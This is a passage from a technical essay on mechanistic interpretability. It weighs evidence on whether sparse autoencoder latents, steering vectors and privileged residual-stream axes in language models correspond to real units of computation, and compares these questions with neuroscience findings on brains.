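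More demanding tests can distinguish learned features from random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared SAE latents with random directions and single coordinates of the same activation. It scored each on passages written to fit the name of a different feature, where a selective feature should score near zero. SAE latents scored 2 to 4 per cent, while random directions and single coordinates scored 36 to 66 per cent because they were active on almost any text. A description that only fits a latent's strongest examples is therefore much less informative than one that also predicts when the latent is inactive.

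An SAE's interpretability score is a weak guide to how useful it is for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.298 between the two across 90 SAEs for three models. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering roughly 65 per cent of the time.

### Checking steering vectors against a dictionary

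In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used an SAE as the standard for judging steering vectors, reasoning that if a vector encodes a concept, decomposing it with an SAE should return that concept's latent more often than chance would. Shukla tested 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.12 per cent for a random ranking of 16,384 latents, and no combination of method and layer was significantly better than chance.

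Gradient training produced the steering vectors that changed behaviour most, and these were nearly at right angles to the dictionary latents for their concepts. Vectors from analytical methods seemed to match the dictionary better, but mostly because they contained latents for formatting and syntax.

This is a useful warning that a vector can change behaviour without matching the concept it is named after. But it counts against the steering vectors only if the dictionary has a latent for each concept, the latent's label is right, and the latent's direction is the one that steering should use. The last assumption can fail even for a perfect dictionary. Suppose a concept of strength c moves the activation to (30c, c), and the next layer uses only the second number. An SAE will learn a column along (30, 1), because the concept appears in the activations along that direction. Gradient training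 will find (0, 1), the most efficient way to affect the next layer. The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, so the steering vector would fail Shukla's test even though each direction is correct for its own purpose.

Another difficulty is that the latents in a standard SAE can't be negative. A steering vector that makes text less formal might subtract a "formal" direction, and the SAE can represent this only if it has a separate latent that points the opposite way.

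Other evidence also makes the dictionary a doubtful standard. *Finding features in transformers contrastive directions* reports the effects of pushing activations by increasing amounts along three kinds of direction in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Some directions came from subtracting one average activation from another, such as the average for Python code from the average for Haskell code. These produced a strong response with much smaller pushes than SAE latents or random directions needed. The bigger effect is not surprising, since the contrast between two programming languages probably combines many narrower features, but the result gives no reason to judge such directions by how well they match single latents.

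Decomposition does work in some cases. For a steering vector that controls whether a model refuses requests, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that three methods picked out the same two latents. Two of the methods decomposed the vector, and the third subtracted the average latent activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. So different methods can agree, at least for a concept that the SAE represents with few latents. However, all three used the same dictionary, and a different one might have given a different pair.

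### Different runs, different latents

If an SAE recovered the network's own list of features, training it again from a different random start should give the same list. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as *identifiable* if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give nearly the same dictionary and latents, apart from their order and sign. Current SAEs fall far short of this. Paulo and Belrose (2025), whom both Noël and Chanin cite, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30 per cent of their features. TopK, the design that did best on artificial data, was more sensitive to the random start than the older ReLU design.

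The 30 per cent overlap between SAEs is probably the most serious evidence against treating any one dictionary as the complete list of features, because it doesn't depend on a benchmark or on how random a baseline is. The unshared 70 per cent could still be real, though. Suppose a network had 100,000 features and each SAE found a random 30,000 of them. Two SAEs would share about 9,000, or 30 per cent of each one's latents, and every latent would be real. Researchers could test this explanation by training more SAEs, since new features should eventually run out. If they never did, it would be more likely that each run was dividing up the same space differently.

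Some apparent disagreement between dictionaries is due to how researchers measure them. To find a latent's causal effect, they usually ablate it at the word where it is most active, but that word depends on the dictionary. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point with slightly different settings, and a latent was most active at the same word in any two of them only about 14 per cent of the time. Differences between dictionaries in a latent's effect accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance with the usual method, and for almost none when Noël measured all six at the same words. The shared starting point made it possible to match latents across the SAEs, which was mostly not possible in Paulo and Belrose's comparison.

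### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can split a smaller one's entries as well as add missing ones. For example, an entry for "dog" might become several entries for different breeds. This feature splitting may provide useful detail, but it means that the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size someone chose.

*Absorption* is worse because it makes a latent's description misleading. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along a direction l and "lion" along another direction n, at right angles to it. The activation for the word "lion" is then l + n, and two dictionaries can reproduce it:

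| Dictionary | Active latents for "lion" | Sum of their strengths |
|---|---|---|
| l and n | 2 | 2 |
| l and (l + n)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

The penalty on activity favours the second dictionary. Its latent for "starts with L" is active on other words that start with L but not on "lion", where the more specific latent has taken over its role. The activation's value along l is still 1, so a later layer that reads along l gets the same value for "lion" as for every other word that starts with L. The network's variable is regular, and the SAE's latent has an exception for "lion" because training rewards sparsity.

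Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own, so that general latents can't rely on specialised ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, for words' first letters in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 and reduced explained variance by two percentage points. But Matryoshka SAEs were also among the designs that recovered under a tenth of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic data, so reducing absorption doesn't ensure that a dictionary recovers most features.

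Training an SAE to reconstruct activations may also give large patterns too much weight, like the methods that missed Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature. Braun and colleagues (2024) found one SAE that used 593 latents for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, although ablating that direction barely changed the model's output after the first word. When they instead trained an SAE to preserve the model's output and later activations, it used two. This change makes sense if one wants units of computation, since it trains the dictionary to capture what later layers use. However, it did not produce a unique list of latents. When they trained SAEs only to preserve the output, different random starts still gave different latents, and the reconstructions led the model to its answers by different internal routes.

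### Dictionaries as instruments

The best reply to these criticisms is that a dictionary can be useful even if it doesn't list the units the network computes with. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for can search millions of latents for hypotheses and then test the promising ones by other means. An incomplete or unstable dictionary will miss things, but those flaws don't count against a latent that passes an intervention test.

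SAEs can also help with directions found by other methods. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to remove irrelevant features from steering vectors. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a method that uses an SAE to measure everything a steering vector changes, then looks for a vector that changes the intended latent with fewer side effects. This method only needs latents that detect the side effects people care about. Researchers can test separately for each use whether trained latents do this better than random directions.

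Defenders can also cite a test on GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had established which variables matter in sentences like "Mary and John went to the store". This let Makelov and colleagues (2025) build a reference dictionary from labelled examples. SAEs trained on these sentences came close to the reference on tests of whether reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour, whether removing the dictionary's contribution destroyed it, and whether editing two latents had the intended effect. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, although they had also received less tuning. When the data are narrow enough, an SAE can therefore find directions that a network uses, but this falls short of a complete dictionary for everything a language model does.

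## How brains and trained networks differ, and what that changes

Arguments about units of computation often draw on both brains and artificial networks. Researchers cite mixed-selectivity cells in frontal cortex to support the view that the units are directions, and concept cells to support the view that they are single neurons. These arguments only work if brains and artificial networks are alike in the relevant respects, and they differ in several of them.

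### Firing rates cannot be negative

A nerve cell fires only when its input passes a threshold, its firing rate cannot fall below zero, and every impulse uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove that similar constraints, namely non-negative firing and a penalty on both activity and connection weights, push each cell towards responding to one factor of a task.

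An example with two cells shows why. Suppose that an animal has to keep track of two independent quantities, a and b, each equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. One code gives each quantity its own cell, and the other mixes them:

$$\text{separate: } \big(a+1,\; b+1\big),\qquad \text{mixed: } \Big(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt2}+\sqrt2,\; \tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt2}+\sqrt2\Big).$$

Apart from their baselines, the two codes differ only by a 45-degree rotation and a flip of one axis. Each baseline is the smallest that keeps its rate at or above zero. If energy use is the average sum of the squared rates, the varying parts use 0.67 in both codes. The baselines add 2 to the separate code and 4 to the mixed one, for totals of 2.67 and 4.67. If rates could be negative, neither code would need a baseline and both would use 0.67.

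The penalty on weights also matters because, without it, cells could avoid most of the activity penalty by firing very weakly, and later cells could use large weights to amplify the weak signals.

Mixing can also use less energy. Suppose a and b are never extreme at the same time, so that |a| + |b| never exceeds 1. The separate code still needs a baseline of 1 in each cell, but the mixed code needs only 0.71, so its squared baselines sum to 1 instead of 2. This fits Whittington and colleagues' finding that brains should entangle factors when the task entangles them.

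The proof strengthens the case for single cells in brains, because it gives a reason to expect selective cells even if nothing else about a population code would prevent mixing. It gives much less reason to expect selective coordinates in the residual stream, where values can be negative as easily as positive and standard training does not penalize large ones. A ReLU neuron's output cannot be negative, but it has no energy penalty, and the gated neurons in many current language models can be strongly negative. The proof also makes mixed selectivity in frontal cortex more interesting. If mixing usually takes more energy, then either the factors in those tasks are entangled or mixing has some benefit that outweighs the extra energy use.

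A cell can signal more than one thing even though its firing rate cannot fall below zero. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells in visual area V4 whose responses vary roughly linearly between the images that excite them most and those that excite them least. Firing below the baseline is therefore informative, much as negative activations are in a gated neuron. The paper compares these cells with Chang and Tsao's face cells, whose responses are close to dot products between a face and one of about 50 shared axes. Each shared axis is a direction in the space of possible faces, so finding one is no evidence against the fact that the cell is a native axis of the brain's activity.

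### Recording a few cells out of many

AI researchers can read every unit in a network, but neuroscientists usually have to work with a small sample. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) uses a benchmark of responses to 3,200 images from 168 recording sites in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area. If one cell in 10,000 were selective for some object, a random sample of 168 cells would include one less than 2 per cent of the time. Failing to find a selective cell is therefore weak evidence that a brain has none. Failing to find a selective neuron in a network is stronger evidence if researchers check every neuron with suitable inputs.

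Brain scans cover far more tissue, but each voxel pools the activity of many cells. If half the cells in a voxel respond more to faces and half respond more to houses, the voxel may respond equally to both, even if each cell is highly selective. A voxel with a clear preference shows that cells with similar preferences sit close together, but it is not direct evidence that any later cell uses the voxel's total activity.

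Sampling also affects comparisons between brains and networks. According to Kostousov and colleagues, earlier work found that the units of vision networks predict neural responses much better than neural responses predict the units. This asymmetry doesn't necessarily mean that the networks contain a great deal that the brain lacks, because a linear regression on 168 sites can only make predictions that vary along 168 dimensions, and a network layer can have thousands.

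To test whether the asymmetry could change, they trained networks with a penalty that changed how quickly variance falls off from one principal component to the next. In the networks that concentrated their variance most, the share of the units' variance that the recordings could explain rose from 12 to 29 per cent, but these networks became somewhat worse at predicting the recordings. Since the recordings were the same, the original asymmetry cannot be due only to what the monkeys' brains lacked.

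### Noise

A nerve cell can respond differently each time an experimenter repeats the same trial, so researchers average over repeats. The monkey benchmark averages 50 presentations of each image, which reduces independent noise about sevenfold. But the monkey has to react to a single presentation, so an average can reveal signals that were too faint for its brain to use at the time.

Because brains are noisy, the size of a signal is a somewhat better guide to its importance in a brain than in an artificial network. Suppose one feature moves an activation by 20 and another moves it by 2. In an artificial network, later weights can recover both without error, which is why Lampinen and colleagues warn against treating variance as a measure of importance. If random noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added to each, a cell with a threshold halfway between a feature's two values would be right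 98 per cent of the time for the large feature but only 58 per cent for the small one.

It is still an imperfect guide, because a later cell can pool many copies of a faint signal. Averaging 100 copies with independent noise would bring accuracy for the small feature back to 98 per cent. Brains therefore have a reason other than saving space to spread a variable over many cells. In motor cortex, Georgopoulos and colleagues used 224 cells to recover three coordinates of movement.

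According to He and colleagues, neuroscientists usually assume there are fewer underlying factors than neurons, while researchers who use sparse autoencoders look for more concepts than the activation has dimensions. The success of population decoding in brains therefore supports the idea that a direction can carry a variable, but it is not evidence for superposition.

### Exact edits and feedback

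Researchers can rerun a trial on a network with one exact change, but they can't do this with an animal. According to He and colleagues, replacing the internal representation of one input with that of another is often technically infeasible in neuroscience, although some researchers have tried.

A failed intervention is also harder to interpret in a brain than in a trained network. When an animal doesn't respond to stimulation, the current may have missed the relevant cells or excited other cells that counteracted their effect.

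Brains are also full of feedback. If an experimenter changes the activity of a brain area, the change may fade, grow or trigger a correction before the animal responds. A transformer computes each layer once for each token, so an edit at layer 10 cannot affect layers 1 to 9 until the model has generated another token and taken it as input. This makes effects much easier to trace than in a brain, although later layers can still compensate for damage, a process researchers call *self-repair*.

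The last difference is that an artificial neuron starts with a dot product, which is only a first approximation of what a nerve cell does. Nerve cells have rich chemistry and distinct functional units inside them, as He and colleagues point out. If parts of a cell carry out separate computations, the cell itself may be too *large* to be the unit of computation, a possibility that neither the population doctrine nor its opponents usually consider.

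### Why the residual stream may have preferred axes

In practice, the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream differ from random directions. This is unexpected because one can rotate the stream and its weights together without changing what the transformer computes, so the coordinates should be no more likely to carry information than random directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute the difference to Adam, a widely used optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights).

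Leaving out some details, Adam changes each weight θᵢ by

$$\Delta\theta_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\delta},$$

where mᵢ is a running average of the weight's gradient, vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient, η is the step size, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays constant, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, so every weight moves by about the same amount however large or small its gradient.

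With Adam, the course of training depends on which axes the computer uses for the weights, even though the function the network computes does not. Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent changes almost only the first weight, while Adam changes both equally. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the gradients about 7.1 and 7.0. Adam again makes equal changes along both axes, but in the original axes this step changes only the first weight. Gradient descent takes the same step with either set of axes.

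The Anthropic team also tested normalisation and rounding in computer arithmetic, and confidently ruled out both as the source. Before each block, a transformer rescales the residual stream and usually multiplies every coordinate by its own learned gain. These gains need not single out individual coordinates, because the next layer's weights can absorb them. Multiplying by a gain g and then by a weight w is the same as multiplying by gw. One common form of normalisation also subtracts the average of all the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1) rather than the individual axes.

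In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) report that a 12-million-parameter language model trained with Adam on simple stories developed *outlier channels*, coordinates with unusually large values. When they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent, the model had no privileged basis. The comparison is clean, but the model is tiny, and *Content based privilege transformer residual streams* notes that Elhage and colleagues did not call Adam the full explanation. A coordinate with unusually large values also need not represent a concept.

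Activations can align with particular axes without Adam if a nonlinearity acts along those axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small image autoencoders using gradient descent with momentum and activation functions that acted along chosen directions instead of the coordinate axes. Bird then swept a narrow cone through activation space and counted the activations inside it at each angle. After training, activations clustered around the chosen directions or their opposites, not around the coordinate axes. This is good evidence that activations in an MLP align with neurons because of the operation that acts on the neurons, rather than how the computer stores them.

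A layer can have specialised units without a nonlinearity at its output. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) predicted one person's brain scans from the units of vision networks. They kept only the units with the largest regression weights, refitted the prediction, and compared the result with the same procedure after a random rotation. In some vision transformers, whose layer outputs have no such nonlinearity, a small subset of the original units predicted the scans better than an equally small subset of rotated ones. The same architecture had more specialised units after training on captioned or unlabelled images than after training to classify labelled images, so training matters as well as architecture. Robinson and Bonner suggest the optimiser as a likely cause, but they did not vary it separately.

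### How rotation tests the axes

To find out whether the native axes are special, researchers can rotate an activation space and see what changes. If Q is a rotation matrix, then QᵀQ is the identity, so for any two activations x and y

$$\|Qx-Qy\|^2=(x-y)^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,(x-y)=\|x-y\|^2.$$

Rotating a network's activations preserves every distance between them, and a linear probe works just as well if its weights are rotated to match. The rotation changes only what each coordinate responds to.

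Most standard measures of similarity between networks give the same score however the activations are rotated. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, list several, including representational similarity analysis, and propose a measure that matches individual units. Each unit in one network divides an equal weight among units in the other, and each receiving unit gets an equal total, so the networks can differ in size. The weights are assigned to make the matched units' responses as similar as possible. Using this measure, they found that the responses of single units match across networks above chance, even in deep layers, and that the same is true of brains.

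*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to several brain systems and to convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. It found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. Nothing built into the networks favored the categories that matter to people, so human priorities cannot fully explain the shared axes.

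They also report that the native axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later cells. Both reductions matter more to a brain than to an artificial network. A connection between two nerve cells takes up space and uses energy, whereas a dense weight matrix needs the same memory and arithmetic even when most of its entries are close to zero.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether privileged axes help networks with their task. They trained 180 image classifiers, some to match the axes of a reference network and others to avoid matching them. The matching networks were significantly more accurate at every layer tested, and the difference was larger for deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear activation functions. But their measure of how well axes match also depends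 on the geometry of the whole population, so training a network to score badly on it may push the network away from a useful geometry as well as from useful axes. A comparison that held the geometry fixed would be more convincing.

### Twelve language models

The residual stream of a language model is a harder case because no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one by one. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but three used the Mamba architecture.

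They used *axis-by-axis matching*. Suppose that two models read the same sentences. For each unit j in the target model, the researchers found the source unit i(j) with the strongest positive or negative correlation on a training set of sentences. They then measured the correlation between the two units on new sentences and averaged over the d target units:

$$s=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\rho\big(\sigma_j\,x_{i(j)},\,y_j\big).$$

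Here x and y are the units' responses, ρ is the correlation, and σⱼ is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the correlation in the training set.

Suppose two models each have two units, one for a and one for b, where a and b are independent and vary equally. The matching score is 1. If we rotate one model's axes by 45 degrees, its units become (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the best correlation with either original unit is 0.71. With 1,000 independent units, a random rotation would lower the score to about 0.1. A drop that large would mean nearly all the agreement depended on the native axes.

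The real fall was much smaller. The researchers used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second copy of itself trained from a different random start. The average score was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a fully random rotation, and the score fell for all 12 pairs.

In two experiments, they also matched the models with brain scans of people who had read the same sentences. They used only the fifth of voxels in the brain's language network that responded most consistently to repeated sentences. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and, as before, every model's score fell.

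The third set of targets covered linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or how strongly a word's meaning involves sight or touch. The native axes also matched these better than random axes did, by 0.018 to 0.054 on average, although not in every model.

Finally, de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that gave the highest score. The result for all the language-responsive voxels, not just the most consistent ones, shows where the native axes fall:

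| Experiment | Random rotation | Native axes | Best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the native axes score about a third of the way from random to the best rotation found. They do relatively worse when the targets are the other models and the linguistic features. The search started from the native axes and may have missed a better rotation, so the shortfall could be larger. de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

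One rotation could fit all 16 linguistic tasks about as well as a separate rotation for each. This shows that the directions for the 23 quantities in those tasks don't interfere with one another much. It is only weak evidence for a hidden set of natural axes, because even the narrowest of the 12 models has 768 dimensions, so a rotation has plenty of axes to align with each quantity.

### A small gap that keeps appearing

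A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variance and a correlation of 0.25 to about 6 per cent, so rotation removes roughly one percentage point. Nearly all of the agreement between single units remains after rotation replaces the original units with new ones, probably because a few large patterns dominate the activations and almost any axis picks up some of them.

The brain correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even for the more consistent voxels, responses in two sessions correlated at only 0.089 in one experiment and 0.131 in the other. After averaging about three sessions, even a perfect prediction would correlate with the result at only about 0.5, so noise alone cannot explain scores below 0.1. The rest of the shortfall comes from using a single unit to predict a voxel, which pools many cells.

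Still, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each model were equally likely to go up or down, all 12 would go the same way about 1 time in 2,000. This slightly overstates the evidence, because four of the models are sizes of GPT-2 and three are sizes of Mamba. For six independent families the chance would be about 1 in 32, but the same pattern appears with several kinds of target and at different depths. One brain result is less secure. When the researchers matched units only by positive correlations, the gap in the second experiment became marginal, which they attribute to an oddity in the largest GPT-2 model.

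The gap also grows during training. In pairs of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, it averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end, so the architecture alone contributes little. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may cause each coordinate of the residual stream to get most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so inherit their tuning. This would connect the weak axes in the stream to the stronger ones in the MLP, but nobody has tested it yet.

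*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to contradict all this. McCann reports that the residual streams of independently trained transformers, up to the size of Pythia-70M, differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. One rotation matrix, fitted on a single batch of activations, was enough to transfer sparse autoencoder dictionaries and steering vectors from one model to another without retraining.

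The two results are compatible if the rotation is almost uniform. De Varda and colleagues measured a gap of at most about 0.02 between models with different random starts, and a test of whether the overall rotation looks random could easily miss a deviation that small. McCann's result matters more for moving a steering vector between models, because it implies that the direction is more stable than its coordinates, which are nearly useless in the second model until one applies the rotation.

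In sensory cortex and in vision and hearing networks, the native axes come much closer to the best rotation than they do in language models. We would expect this if nonlinearities create strong axes and optimisers create weak ones, since nerve cells and the units of those networks have thresholds while the residual stream does not. De Varda and colleagues suggest instead that language encourages mixing because it requires the same activation to serve many purposes at once. We cannot separate these explanations using this comparison, because the language models differ from the other systems in both subject matter and architecture. Robinson and Bonner's specialised units in vision transformers count somewhat against an explanation based only on nonlinearities at the output. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of the 12 language models would help to decide, because it would keep the subject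 matter the same.

### Shared axes and shared computation

An axis can recur across many systems without being a unit of computation in any of them. Suppose every network trained on some data stores a concept c as (3c, c), and the next layer uses only the second number. The first coordinate would match perfectly across networks and score worse after rotation, so it would pass every test in the study of 12 models. It would still not affect any network's output. Shared training data could easily produce such by-products.

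Two networks can compute with the same variable even if they store it along different directions. One might store it along (1, 0) and the other along (0.6, 0.8), with later weights in each network that read the variable from the right direction.

de Varda and colleagues also found that linear decoders for linguistic features rely on fewer units with the native axes than after random rotations, and suggest that this could reduce interference between computations. But they fitted those decoders themselves. To find out whether the model's own later layers benefit, researchers could compare the decoders' weights with the model's, or ablate native and rotated axes by the same amount and compare the effects on the next word.

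Similarity between a network and a brain is even weaker evidence. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether a good fit identifies the right model. They linearly transformed the activations of 20 vision models to fit 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They used each fitted model to generate artificial judgements, then checked whether a comparison of all 20 would pick the model that had produced them. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had produced the judgements, so a good fit to human data can't establish that a model represents objects as people do.

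A single similarity score can also fail to show which properties two systems share. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, simulated a brain that encoded an object's two position coordinates, size, angle and colour. One artificial network kept only the position, and another kept only the size, angle and colour. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard measure, scored each network's similarity to the brain at 0.99 out of 1, though the two networks had no properties in common.

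Kamitani proposes comparing changes instead, such as the change from an inanimate object to an animal. One can estimate the change's effect on the network directly, or estimate its effect on brain activity and translate that into network activations. The two results should agree if the brain and the network respond to the change in the same way. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, the simulated networks scored about 0.02 for properties they kept and about 0.57 for those they had lost.

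A comparison of real brain scans from five people with three vision networks found the closest agreement for animacy, at 0.39 (lower is closer), and the next best of the six main properties scored 0.52. Because agreement depends heavily on the property, separate scores are more informative than an overall score. They also matter for practical uses of these models. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes tools for identifying which parts of a vision network match brain activity, partly for autism research that uses models of the typical brain as a baseline. If the baseline includes features that no brain has, researchers could mistake a flaw in the model for a difference between people.

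Even a perfect match for every property would not settle the use claim. Two systems could have identical activations, (3c, c), at one stage, while the next stage uses only the first number in one system and only the second in the other. Setting the first number to zero would remove the concept from the first system's later computation but have no effect on the second system's.
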